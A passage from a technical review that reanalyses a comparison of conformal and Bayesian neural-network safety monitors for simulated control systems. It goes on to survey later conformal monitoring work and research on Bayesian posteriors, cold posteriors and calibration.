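| Helicopter | 29 | 99.43 / 97.21 / 6.12 | 97.37 / 84.24 / 13.55 | 97.66 / 91.60 / 16.03 |

Averaged over the six systems, the conformal monitor's network was right for 99.68% of states, and the monitor caught 99.53% of the errors. The figures for VI are 98.95% and 86.18%. For HMC, the paper's text gives 98.27% and 95.27%, but the rows above average 98.34% and 95.94%, which doesn't change the ranking. The text also gives an average rejection rate of 9.87% for HMC, while the rows average 11.87%. VI caught less than 85% of the errors on three systems, although according to the paper the Bayesian monitors always caught at least that share.

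Detection rates are hard to compare when the networks make different numbers of errors. On the water tanks, HMC caught 93.3% of its errors and VI only 74.9%. But the HMC network made 187 errors in 10,000 states and the VI network made 42, so HMC missed about 12.5 errors and VI about 10.5. HMC also rejected six times as many predictions as VI.

The numbers of missed errors and rejections are therefore more useful than the rates. The next table gives both, per 10,000 states. (The missed errors are approximate, because they come from multiplying averages over five runs.)

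| System | Conformal: missed / rejected | VI: missed / rejected | HMC: missed / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0 / 537 | 4.5 / 146 | 3.2 / 968 |
| Nerve cell | 0 / 395 | 21.8 / 604 | 1.0 / 2,184 |
| Water tanks | 0 / 440 | 10.5 / 106 | 12.5 / 656 |
| Cruise controller | 0 / 363 | 6.6 / 367 | 3.6 / 775 |
| Artificial pancreas | 0 / 497 | 2.0 / 536 | 5.4 / 934 |
| Helicopter | 1.6 / 612 | 41.4 / 1,355 | 19.7 / 1,603 |

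On all six systems, the conformal monitor missed fewer errors and rejected fewer predictions than HMC, so it was better however missed errors are weighed against rejections. It also beat VI on both counts on four systems. On the pendulum and the water tanks, VI missed more errors but rejected far fewer predictions.

### When the conformal monitor is cheaper

On the pendulum, VI made 28 errors per 10,000 states, against 45 for the conformal monitor's network, and rejected about a quarter as many predictions. The conformal monitor did better only on detection, so the claim that the frequentist approach wins on every metric is wrong.

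Leaving computing and tuning aside, the break-even cost of a miss follows from two differences:

extra errors missed by VI = 28 × (1 − 0.8381) ≈ 4.53

rejections saved by VI = 537 − 146 = 391

break-even = 391 / 4.53 ≈ 86.

The conformal monitor is therefore preferable only if one missed error is worse than about 86 rejections. On the water tanks, VI missed 10.53 more errors but made 334 fewer rejections, so the threshold there is about 32 rejections per missed error.

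If each rejection stops a machine for ten seconds, 86 rejections add up to about 14 minutes of lost work. The conformal monitor is clearly better if a missed error means a crash that takes a day to repair, but VI is better if it means a dropped parcel that somebody picks up in a minute.

The break-even for false negatives is higher than these figures suggest, because the experiment counted false negatives and false alarms together. If half of the extra errors accepted with VI on the pendulum were harmless false alarms, an accepted false negative would have to be as bad as about 173 rejections before the conformal monitor became the better choice. Bortolussi and colleagues don't report the split, and they didn't design the rejection rules to target false negatives alone.

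The break-even is also uncertain because VI missed only about 23 pendulum errors over the five runs. Even if those misses were independent, a 95% interval for the break-even would run from about 57 to 134.

The networks' accuracy also varied a lot. In a separate test in the same paper, the ordinary network was more accurate than VI on the pendulum (99.84% to 99.47%), reversing their order in the main results. On the helicopter, VI was more accurate in the separate test (99.32% to 98.33%) but less accurate in the main results (97.37% to 99.43%). The ranking on a single system may therefore depend on details of training as much as on the choice between the two approaches.

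### How much a detection rate of 100% proves

The conformal monitor caught every error on five of the six systems, but there were few errors to catch. Suppose the monitor misses a share m of errors in the long run. If the errors are independent, the chance that it catches all n errors in a test is (1 − m)^n. The largest m that the test can't rule out at the 95% level makes this chance 5%, so

upper bound on m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

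After retraining, the conformal monitor's network made 4 errors in 10,000 states on the water tanks, and the monitor caught all of them. With so few errors, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the monitor's miss rate is 53%. A monitor that misses half of all errors would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four.

The bound falls slowly as the number of errors increases. It is 22% for the cruise controller's 12 errors before retraining and 6.4% for the pendulum's 45. Averaging over five runs helps less than it might seem to, because all five used the same test states, and a state that misleads one network may well mislead the others.

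To get the bound below 1%, the monitor would have to catch 299 errors without a miss. At 4 errors per 10,000 states, that would take about 750,000 test states, and a more accurate network would require even more because it makes fewer errors. The exact checker takes about 4 minutes to label 100 states of the water tanks, so labelling all 750,000 would take about three weeks.

For safety, the number of missed errors per prediction matters more than the share of errors missed, and the test is more informative about the number per prediction. With no misses in 10,000 states, the upper bound is about 3 misses per 10,000 predictions. That is still high for a monitor that runs continuously, because at ten predictions per second it would allow about 3 misses every 17 minutes.

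### Computing time

The conformal monitor took between 1.4 and 4 milliseconds to make a prediction and decide whether to reject it. HMC took about 8 to 15 milliseconds, and VI took up to 31. (The paper's introduction gives a range of up to 0.3 seconds, which is about ten times the longest time in its results.) Even 31 milliseconds would matter only in the fastest systems.

On the smaller systems, initial training took a few minutes for the conformal monitor and usually 10 to 15 minutes for the Bayesian ones. On the helicopter, it took 6.5 minutes for the conformal monitor, 194 minutes for VI and 121 minutes for HMC. Even three hours matters little for an aircraft, though, if engineers have to train the monitor only once.

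Both approaches need labelled states, and labelling can take far longer than training. At 4 minutes per 100 states, labelling the 20,000 states for the water tanks would take about 13 hours, so the extra ten minutes that VI needed for training hardly matter.

These training times don't include the search for good settings. All the ordinary networks trained well with the same initial settings, but the Bayesian ones needed careful tuning for each system. The drawback of this became clear when the researchers retrained the monitors on new data.

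### Active learning and a tuning failure

Active learning means letting a model choose which new examples to label. Random sampling wastes labels on states that the network already handles well, so Bortolussi and colleagues used the monitor's own rejections to find the difficult ones:

1. Draw 100,000 new states without labels.
2. Run the monitor and keep only the states whose predictions it rejects.
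3. Label these states with the simulator or the exact checker.
4. Add about 70% of them to the training set and the rest to the set that teaches the monitor when to reject.
5. Retrain the network and the rejection rule.

Needless rejections add work to this procedure, because somebody has to label every rejected state. On the nerve cell, at their initial rejection rates, the conformal monitor would send about 4,000 of the 100,000 states for labelling, while the HMC monitor would send nearly 22,000.

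The conformal version needs an extra stage because credibility is so sensitive that the initial rule rejects too many states. Before choosing which states to learn from, Bortolussi and colleagues drew another 50,000 states and temporarily added the rejected ones to the calibration set, which gave them a steadier rule for making that choice.

Active learning raised the conformal monitor's average accuracy from 99.68% to 99.82% and lowered its rejection rates from 3.46–6.75% to 0.51–4.52%. The control was passive learning, which retrained the monitors on the same number of new states drawn at random. It improved the conformal monitor only a little.

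Both Bayesian monitors also improved after retraining. VI's average detection rate rose from 86.18% to 91.85%, while its rejection rate fell from 5.19% to 2.36%. HMC's detection rate fell from 95.27% to 91.68%, but its accuracy rose from 98.27% to 99.30%, which left fewer errors to catch. It missed errors in about 6 of every 10,000 states, down from about 8. One round on the helicopter took 26 minutes for the conformal monitor, about 10 hours for VI and about 15 hours for HMC.

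The stated conformal coverage is no longer exact after active learning. The guarantee needs the calibration states to resemble the states that the monitor will meet in use, and active learning leaves too many difficult states in the calibration set. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that the guarantee survives because they add the same kind of states to the training and calibration sets, but this does not make the calibration set resemble the states met in use. The prediction sets probably become larger than necessary, which is safer than making them too small.

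The tuning failure happened on the water tanks, when they retrained the HMC monitor on randomly drawn states and kept the old settings:

| HMC on the water tanks | Accuracy | Detection rate | Rejection rate | Missed errors per 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 97.50% | 96.80% | 5.04% | 8 |
| More data, old settings | 91.86% | 52.58% | 11.31% | 386 |
| More data, new settings | 98.59% | 96.45% | 3.63% | 5 |

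Adding data made the monitor miss nearly 50 times as many errors, but after re-tuning it did slightly better than it had before the data was added. The fault was therefore in the computation rather than in the information the data provided. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that the new data changed the distribution, so the old settings no longer suited it. Another possible reason is that each extra example adds a term to the log posterior. This makes the log posterior steeper, and an HMC step size that used to work can become too large.

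This failure is a serious practical argument against using HMC in a monitor that engineers update regularly. A team that collects new driving data every month would have to tune the sampler again each time, or at least check whether it needs tuning. The check is easy here, because a fall in accuracy from 97.5% to 91.9% is obvious on held-out data, but a team that assumed more data could only help might not run it.

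The conformal monitor also needs tuning. With a well-chosen error level, the "risky" rule with its second conformal layer matched the initial detection rate and rejected fewer predictions. But the suitable levels differed between systems, ranging from 0.057 to 0.1 for the artificial pancreas and from 0.03 to 0.11 for the helicopter.

### Why the Bayesian monitors fell behind

Bortolussi and colleagues think the likely reason is that the Bayesian monitor approximates at three steps. VI and HMC only approximate the posterior. The monitor then reduces the posterior's predictions to a mean and a variance. Finally, the Gaussian process used to decide whether to reject is also approximate, and the earlier errors carry over into it.

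The results give some support to the first part of this explanation. The failure on the water tanks shows that poor sampling can ruin an HMC monitor. HMC's network was also less accurate than VI's on four of the six systems, although HMC should beat VI if it runs long enough, since its draws approach the true posterior. Either the chains hadn't explored the posterior properly or the posterior predicted poorly, perhaps because of the standard normal prior. The paper reports no convergence checks that could show which.

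The second part is true, since a mean and a variance do lose information. Suppose half of the networks give a state a 0% probability of being unsafe and the other half give it 20%. The mean is 10% and the variance is 0.01. Both are the same for a state that about 1.2% of the networks give 100% and the rest give 8.9%, so the Bayesian monitor has to treat the two states alike, although only the second has networks that are certain of danger. This loss might explain why the Bayesian monitor did no better than the conformal one, but it doesn't explain why it did worse, because the conformal monitor uses even less information. Its confidence and credibility depend only on a single network's top probability.

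The effect of the third part, the Gaussian process, is unknown because the conformal monitor used a support vector classifier instead. If the Gaussian process limited the Bayesian monitor's performance, a Bayesian network with a support vector classifier might have done much better. Bortolussi and colleagues didn't test that combination.

The monitors also operated at different points on the trade-off between misses and rejections. VI rejected 1.46% of predictions on the pendulum, and it is unknown how many errors it would have caught at the conformal monitor's 5.37%. The default settings don't remove these differences, because they weight a miss more heavily when the network is more accurate. With the helicopter accuracies above, one caught error counts as much as about 174 needless rejections for the conformal monitor and about 42 for HMC. Part of HMC's lower detection rate on the helicopter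 could therefore reflect a more lenient rejection rule.

A third gap in the design is that it does not include a Bayesian network with conformal calibration, the combination that Cairoli and colleagues later proposed. The experiment changes the network, the uncertainty measure and the rejection rule all at once. Adding such a monitor could separate the effect of the network from the effect of the uncertainty measure.

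A fairer test would apply the same rejection rule to the outputs of all the networks and compare missed errors at equal rejection rates. Bortolussi and colleagues published their code, so this would not be a large project.

The six systems were also poorly suited to showing the strengths of the Bayesian approach. The pendulum had about 14,000 training states for only two variables. Spread evenly, they would be less than one degree apart in angle, so almost every test state would have a close neighbour in the training set and little epistemic uncertainty would be left to measure. The helicopter had 70,000 states, which can't come close to filling a space with 29 dimensions. VI had its worst result there, missing 41 errors per 10,000 states, although such sparse data might be expected to favour a Bayesian monitor. The helicopter network has 531 weights, about twice as many as the pendulum's,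 so its posterior is harder to approximate.

Bortolussi and colleagues expected the Bayesian approach to do better with noise and partial observability, but this experiment included neither. When states are exact and noise-free, as they were here, the conformal monitor is the sensible default because it is easier to train and VI did better only where misses mattered fairly little.

### Later conformal monitors

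Three of the five authors went on to develop the conformal approach. In their 2023 tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues give its coverage guarantee as the reason, but that guarantee isn't new evidence about error rates.

The 2021 monitor outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", and it can't properly handle systems that evolve randomly. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) instead predicts an interval for how far the system will stay from breaking a safety rule. If the whole interval is above zero, the monitor predicts safety, and if the whole interval is below zero, it predicts a violation. If the interval contains zero, the result is uncertain. The monitor therefore doesn't need a separate rejection rule or the penalties and thresholds that complicate the 2021 comparison.

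A single interval can be too wide to be useful when the system might do several different things. For example, a car at a junction may be safe if it turns left or right but break a rule if it drives straight on. An interval that covers all three manoeuvres contains zero and gives little information about any of them. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to generate possible futures. It then sorts the futures by manoeuvre and calibrates each group separately. Coverage then holds for each manoeuvre instead of only on average, provided that each has enough calibration data. In four case studies, the intervals were much narrower than those of monitors that ignore the manoeuvre. The method combines the two approaches by using conformal prediction to correct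 the errors of a learned probability distribution over futures.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) aims the guarantee at one kind of error, missed or late alarms. Its monitor tells test pilots when to abort a manoeuvre. In the paper's simulations, an aircraft with uncertain parameters became unsafe when its sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity, and the monitor had to raise the alarm a quarter of a second earlier. The paper calibrates the monitor only on unsafe flights, so the guarantee limits the share of unsafe flights for which no alarm comes in time. This is much closer to what a pilot cares about than coverage averaged over all states.

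Feldman and colleagues used 50 unsafe flights for each monitor, repeated the experiment with 10 such datasets and tested on 500 flights. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. A simpler score, which compared the predicted acceleration directly with the acceleration limit, separated safe from unsafe flights at least as well. They point out that such a score isn't always available, because some safety rules need a slow structural analysis or a pilot's judgement.

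According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), this kind of guarantee can't limit the miss rate to less than 1/(N + 1) with N unsafe examples. Fifty flights therefore allow a limit of about 2%, and a limit of 0.1% would need 999 unsafe examples. Simulators can produce that many, but real accidents are too rare.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates in the opposite direction. Its monitor is for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The calibration set contains only successful runs, which are easier to collect than failures. The statistical guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not the share of failures that the monitor misses.

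A monitor that triggers a fallback changes which states the system visits, which can break exchangeability. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, deal with this by calibrating twice. First they measure how much a learned model overestimates the safety of the fallback, and they subtract a margin for that error before deciding when to switch. Then they run the system with the new switching rule and calibrate again on whole runs, so the second guarantee applies to the behaviour that the rule produces.

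Another version uses several independently trained models, each with its own calibration. The system stays with the normal controller as long as at least one model predicts that the next state is safe. Relying on the most optimistic estimate weakens the first guarantee, because with five models that each fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. This version therefore needs the second calibration.

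*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal prediction at an earlier stage. Its method learns a model of how the system moves, puts conformal error margins around the model's predictions, and computes which states the system could reach within those margins. The method is useful when engineers have neither reliable equations nor an exact checker to provide labels.

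None of these guarantees takes account of how much harm an error does. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, bring the cost into the calibration itself. Their method adjusts the error level δ after every step:

new δ = old δ + γ × (α − L).

Here α is the target error rate and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The loss L is 0 if the true value was within the predicted margin and 1 if it was outside but the system broke no safety constraint. If the system also broke a safety constraint, L is 1 + β × severity, where severity runs from 0 to 1 and the designer chooses the weight β.

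With α = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and β = 10, a correct prediction raises δ by 0.0005, which makes the margins slightly narrower. A harmless miss lowers δ by 0.0095. A miss with a severity of 0.5 gives L = 6 and lowers δ by 0.0595, so the controller immediately becomes much more cautious. With β = 0, either miss would lower δ by 0.0095.

In the experiments, this version violated safety constraints less often than the one that ignores cost, and its violations did less harm. It also doesn't require exchangeability, because it keeps adjusting as conditions change. But its guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't limit how bad the first serious error can be.

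Direct comparisons of the two approaches are still rare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares Bayesian inference with conformal prediction in image networks, reports no earlier systematic comparison of the two, though it describes a 2023 study by Khurjekar and Gerstoft on estimating the direction of a signal. In that study, conformal prediction reached the required coverage and Monte Carlo dropout did not. Monte Carlo dropout is a Bayesian approximation that takes little computation. It switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the network's outputs change. As with the 2021 monitors, a poor result for an approximation doesn't show how well the exact posterior would have done.

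## Tests of how far approximate Bayesian inference can be trusted

The Bayesian monitors mostly did worse than the conformal one on the six simulated systems, and the experiment couldn't show why. VI and HMC may have approximated the posterior badly, or the posterior itself may have predicted badly because the prior or the model was wrong. More computation can help with the first problem but not the second, so anyone using Bayesian inference needs to know which problem they have.

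### Where errors enter

A Bayesian monitor can go wrong at five points between the prior and the decision to reject.

| Source of error | Example | Does more computing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The prior favours networks that behave nothing like the real system | No, though more data usually weakens a bad prior |
| Likelihood (the model of how the data arise) | The model leaves out the 2 metres that fog adds to every reading | No, and more data makes the monitor surer of a wrong answer |
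| Approximation of the posterior | VI allows only a simple family of distributions, or HMC stops too early | For HMC, usually. For VI, only with a richer family |
| Finite sampling | None of the 100 draws comes from the 1% of networks that predict danger | Yes |
| Summary numbers | Two very different sets of outputs have the same mean and variance | No. The designer has to keep more numbers and learn a rule for them |

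The error from finite sampling is the easiest to fix. If the networks' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 100 independent draws has a standard error of 0.03, and 10,000 draws reduce it to 0.003.

Artificial data can also show whether poor predictions come from a bad computation or from a bad prior or likelihood. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) generated data from the prior and the model, so both were correct by construction. The exact posterior must then give the best predictions on average, and any shortfall comes from the computation. Their networks had one to three hidden layers of ten neurons, about the size of the monitors' networks. HMC passed the test, because making the posterior sharper or flatter only made its predictions worse.

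If an HMC monitor fails on artificial data, engineers should fix the sampler. If it passes there but fails on real data, they should check the prior and the likelihood.

### The large HMC study

Sampling the posterior accurately is much harder for networks that classify photographs. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to do this. They wanted to know how a nearly exact posterior behaves, and they don't recommend the method for practical use.

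Their main experiment used a 20-layer network and 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each step of HMC needs the slope of the landscape over all the training data, so it costs one full pass through the images. With a prior standard deviation of 0.447 and a step size of 0.00001, their rule for the length of each path gives

steps per sample = π × 0.447 / (2 × 0.00001) ≈ 70,000.

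The HMC run used three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. Each sample took 70,000 passes through the data, for a total of about 61 million. An ordinary network took 500 passes and VI took 800. A deep ensemble, which here averages the outputs of 50 ordinary networks started from different random weights, took 25,000. HMC therefore needed about 2,400 times as many passes as the ensemble. With the chains in parallel and each sample taking roughly an hour, it ran for about twelve days.

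To check whether the chains had run long enough, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within each one. The two were nearly the same for 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights differed greatly from chain to chain. Agreement in the predictions is what matters, because very different weights can produce the same predictions. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) similarly found no gain from combining ten HMC runs in a small example. However, comparing chains cannot rule out the possibility that they all missed the same region.

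The next table gives the results in percent. The corrupted images are test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. For HMC, the "same answer" columns compare one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Same answer as HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same answer as HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| VI | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
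| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |

On normal images, the more closely a method matched HMC, the more accurate it was. This is good evidence that the posterior was sound on those images and that the approximations lost accuracy. VI gave a different answer from HMC on about one image in nine, so a bad result for VI is only weak evidence against the exact posterior.

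HMC clearly beat VI here, which also casts doubt on the HMC monitor from the six systems, whose network was less accurate than VI's on four of them. The most likely explanation is that the monitor's chains were too short or badly tuned, although its prior was also different. A monitor wouldn't need 512 chips to do better. Izmailov and colleagues also tested HMC on five small regression problems, using a network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. Each experiment ran on one graphics card, and HMC matched or beat the other methods on nearly every measure.

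A monitor also has to detect unfamiliar inputs, and here the gain from HMC was small. The study showed photographs of house numbers to the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how often a familiar image got a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. The figure was 88% for HMC and 85% for the ensemble, but 99% for the Mahalanobis method, a specialised detector. With unfamiliar photographs that resembled the training images more closely, the figures were 86%, 85% and 88%. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, a purpose-built detector looks like a much better choice than a more exact posterior.

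Later work has mostly strengthened the case for ensembles. According to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), large ensembles of ordinary networks, known as deep ensembles, generally match or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on familiar data. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls deep ensembles the empirical state of the art for large models, but notes that their memory use grows with each member. This hardly matters for a monitor, since ten copies of the pendulum network would have 2,610 weights in total.

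### Why HMC did worse on corrupted images

HMC was the most accurate method on normal images but the least accurate on corrupted ones, where it did no better than a single ordinary network. This surprised people because robustness to unfamiliar conditions is one of the main reasons for using Bayesian methods.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why Bayesian neural networks can do badly under covariate shift, when the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. With the strongest pixelation, a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network. On handwritten digits with artificial fog, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

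The simplest case is a pixel that is black in every training image. Its value is always zero, so the network multiplies the pixel's weight by zero. The training data therefore carry no information about that weight, and its posterior is identical to its prior. If noise lights up the pixel when the network is in use, each network in the posterior multiplies the pixel's value by a random number.

Because neural networks are nonlinear, these random contributions do not cancel in the average. For example, a neuron might output its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is usually −1, it usually outputs 0. If random weights add a term with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 to this input, the neuron's average output across the networks rises to about 0.76.

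An ordinary network does not have this problem because training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pulls useless weights to zero. A deep ensemble averages such networks, so it does not have the problem either.

The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs is constant in the training data, which is common in control systems. Suppose a car has two range sensors that always agreed during training, and part of its monitor computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from their readings. Each weight has a standard normal prior. The data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ to within a standard deviation of 0.1, but they contain no information about the difference. In this case we can calculate both the exact posterior and the best approximation by independent normal distributions, which is a common form of VI:

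| Standard deviation of | When it matters | Exact posterior | VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ + w₂ | The sensors agree | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| w₁ | The first sensor reads 1 unit too high | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Variational inference slightly overestimates uncertainty when the sensors agree and underestimates it by a factor of seven when one of them fails. It can't represent two weights that each vary a lot while their sum stays fixed, so it gives both weights narrow distributions.

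VI can therefore look more robust than HMC in an accuracy test because it has missed most of the uncertainty. A monitor can use that uncertainty to reject a prediction when the networks disagree about input from a failed sensor. The accuracy figures above count every prediction, so they don't show whether HMC would miss more errors than an ensemble at the same rejection rate. I would want to see that comparison before ruling out HMC for unfamiliar conditions.

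The same paper proposes a prior that tightly constrains the weights in directions where the training inputs never vary. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on most kinds of damage, though it still did worse than an ordinary network when the contrast changed. A monitor's designer has reason to be careful with this prior, because in the two-sensor example it would shrink the standard deviation of w₁ from 0.71 to about 0.05 and remove the warning about the failed sensor.

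### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel and colleagues had found that Bayesian networks predicted better when they deliberately made the posterior too sharp. They raised it to a power set by a temperature T:

cooled posterior ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T).

T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. If one set of weights is three times as probable as another at T = 1, it is 3^10, or about 59,000, times as probable at T = 0.1.

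On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single ordinary network. Cooling it below T = 0.1 reversed that, and the advantage persisted down to T = 0.0001. On a collection of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. If the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all right, no temperature should beat 1 on average, so at least one of them had to be wrong. (Wenzel and colleagues also found that several earlier papers had cooled their posteriors, in one case through a programming mistake.)

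They themselves mainly suspected the prior. When they drew networks from a standard normal prior, each network put nearly all images into the same few classes, which a sensible classifier wouldn't be expected to do. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect.

The HMC study instead attributed the effect to data augmentation, which means training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. These copies change the amount of evidence in a way that the likelihood ignores. Without augmentation, the effect on CIFAR-10 disappeared. Augmentation can't explain the film review results, where HMC also did best at T = 1, because Wenzel and colleagues had a clean likelihood there too. The HMC study used a much narrower prior for the reviews, with a variance of about 1/40 instead of 1, which may be part of the reason.

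The way people build datasets could also contribute to the cold posterior effect. If a dataset includes an image only when three independent labellers agree, each label carries the evidence of three, and the correct likelihood is the cube of the usual one. Cooling the likelihood to T = 1/3 would then correct it. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) finds that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the resulting posterior fits the training data too loosely.

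The most recent evidence points to the approximation as the source of the cold posterior effect. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested seven inference methods with up to four families of priors on three image collections, without data augmentation. The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of prior family, which made little difference. VI improved markedly with cooling, whereas methods that train a set of networks and push them apart changed much less. They didn't test HMC, and they kept the width of each prior fixed, so a badly chosen width could still matter.

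Cheng and colleagues mention that VI may behave this way because it can overestimate the variance of predictions even while it underestimates the variance of the weights. The two-sensor example shows this pattern. Cooling to T = 0.5 halves the variances, which lowers VI's standard deviation for w₁ + w₂ from 0.14 to the correct 0.10. But it also lowers the standard deviation of w₁ from 0.10 to 0.07, further below the correct value of 0.71.

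They advise choosing the inference method first and then tuning the temperature on held-out data. For a safety monitor, those data should include cases with failed sensors and bad weather. A team that tuned only on normal driving would pick the colder posterior, which would make the monitor even less able to detect a fault.

### Does a posterior measure uncertainty at all?

Melev and Kauermann reject the usual reading of the posterior altogether. They start from the fact that Bayes' rule solves an optimisation problem. Among all distributions q over networks, the posterior is the one that minimises

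(average of −log p(D | w) for w drawn from q) + KL(q ‖ prior).

This is the negative ELBO, with any distribution allowed instead of only those in a simple family. The formula has no term for how often the resulting predictions will be right. They conclude that a posterior is a weighted ensemble of models, and that a 95% interval is only a range that holds 95% of the ensemble's weight.

They support this with a simulation of a linear model with 20 coefficients and only 30 observations. They tried 21 priors centred on values from −10 to 10, while the true coefficients were scattered around zero. Intervals that should have contained 90% of new observations contained less than that with every prior, and only about half with the worst ones.

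The argument from optimisation is weaker than it looks, because the posterior can solve an optimisation problem and still be the correct conditional probability if one accepts the prior and the model. Similarly, the mean of a set of numbers is still their mean even though it minimises the total squared distance to them.

Hardly anyone accepts the prior, because nobody believes that a network's weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis sympathetic to Bayesian methods, concedes that individual weights have no interpretable effect, so nobody can write down an informed prior for them. If the prior doesn't represent anyone's beliefs, there is little reason to think the posterior does.

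Defenders reply that the prior over weights should not be judged alone, because it and the network's architecture together determine which functions are likely. The architecture seems to have the larger influence. In the HMC study, three different priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the film reviews.

In the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) points out that a single network trained to tell cats from dogs will give an answer even for a picture of a pizza. As another defence, Miani proposes varying the weights in every direction that leaves the network's predictions on the training data unchanged. If the answer for a new input changes a lot, the data never determined it. In the two-sensor example, this gives a standard deviation of 0 when the sensors agree and 0.71 when the first is off by one unit, and VI missed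 nearly all of the 0.71.

This seems to me the best argument for the Bayesian side, because it survives the objection about belief. 

The data and the architecture determine whether networks that fit the data equally well disagree about a new input, and the prior only affects how large the disagreement looks.

According to the same thesis, Bayesian deep learning "over-promises but under-delivers" at scale, because rich distributions take too much computation and simpler ones bring little advantage over an ordinary network. Its method is meant to avoid this trade-off, and the thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs for large models.

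Some defenders also count the success of deep ensembles as a success for Bayesian inference, since their predictions are closer to HMC's than VI's are. The results on normal images fit this view. On corrupted images, however, the ensemble was six percentage points more accurate than HMC, so it must have gained by departing from the posterior.

A monitor's designer can leave much of this dispute open, because disagreement between the networks is useful whenever it predicts errors on held-out cases.

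### What conformal calibration repairs

Cairoli and colleagues suggest putting a conformal layer on top of a Bayesian predictor, which can be done in several ways. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes one in which the score of an answer is based on the probability that the Bayesian model gives it. Average coverage doesn't depend on the model being right, but if it is, the prediction sets are also the best possible ones with that coverage, under some technical conditions.

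*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reweights the posterior draws as if each candidate answer had been part of the training data, which removes the need for a separate calibration set. It also covers grouped data, such as several drives by each of several cars.

Calibration corrects the overall scale of the uncertainty, but not its distribution between easy and hard cases. Suppose a Bayesian monitor estimates the distance to an obstacle, and 10% of driving is in fog. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in clear weather and 3 metres in fog. Two monitors both get these figures wrong:

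| | Stated standard deviation, clear / fog | 95% interval after calibration, clear / fog | Coverage, clear / fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | 0.5 m / 1.5 m | ±2.0 m / ±5.9 m | 95% / 95% |
| Wrong ratio | 1 m / 1 m | ±2.5 m / ±2.5 m | 99% / 60% |

The monitor with the wrong scale is overconfident in all conditions, and before calibration its 95% intervals contain the true value only 67% of the time. Doubling their width brings coverage to 95% in all conditions. The monitor with the wrong ratio gives intervals of the right width in clear weather but doesn't widen them in fog, where errors are larger. Calibration brings its average coverage to 95%, but the intervals are then needlessly wide in clear weather and still too narrow in fog.

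So the Bayesian part is useful only if it gets the ratio right. If its estimated uncertainty rises no more in fog than an ordinary network's, the combination takes more computation without improving protection.

Calibration can also expose a bad prior. When Melev and Kauermann used 30 extra observations to widen their Bayesian intervals, coverage reached the 90% target for priors centred between −5 and 5, but the intervals became wider as the prior moved away from the truth. If calibration makes the intervals several times wider, a designer has good reason to re-examine the model.

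### How much a small calibration set can vary

An unlucky calibration set can also leave coverage below the target, and the shortfall can be large when the set is small. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the method uses the 91st smallest score as its cut-off. The share of the population below that score depends on which 100 examples the team happened to collect.

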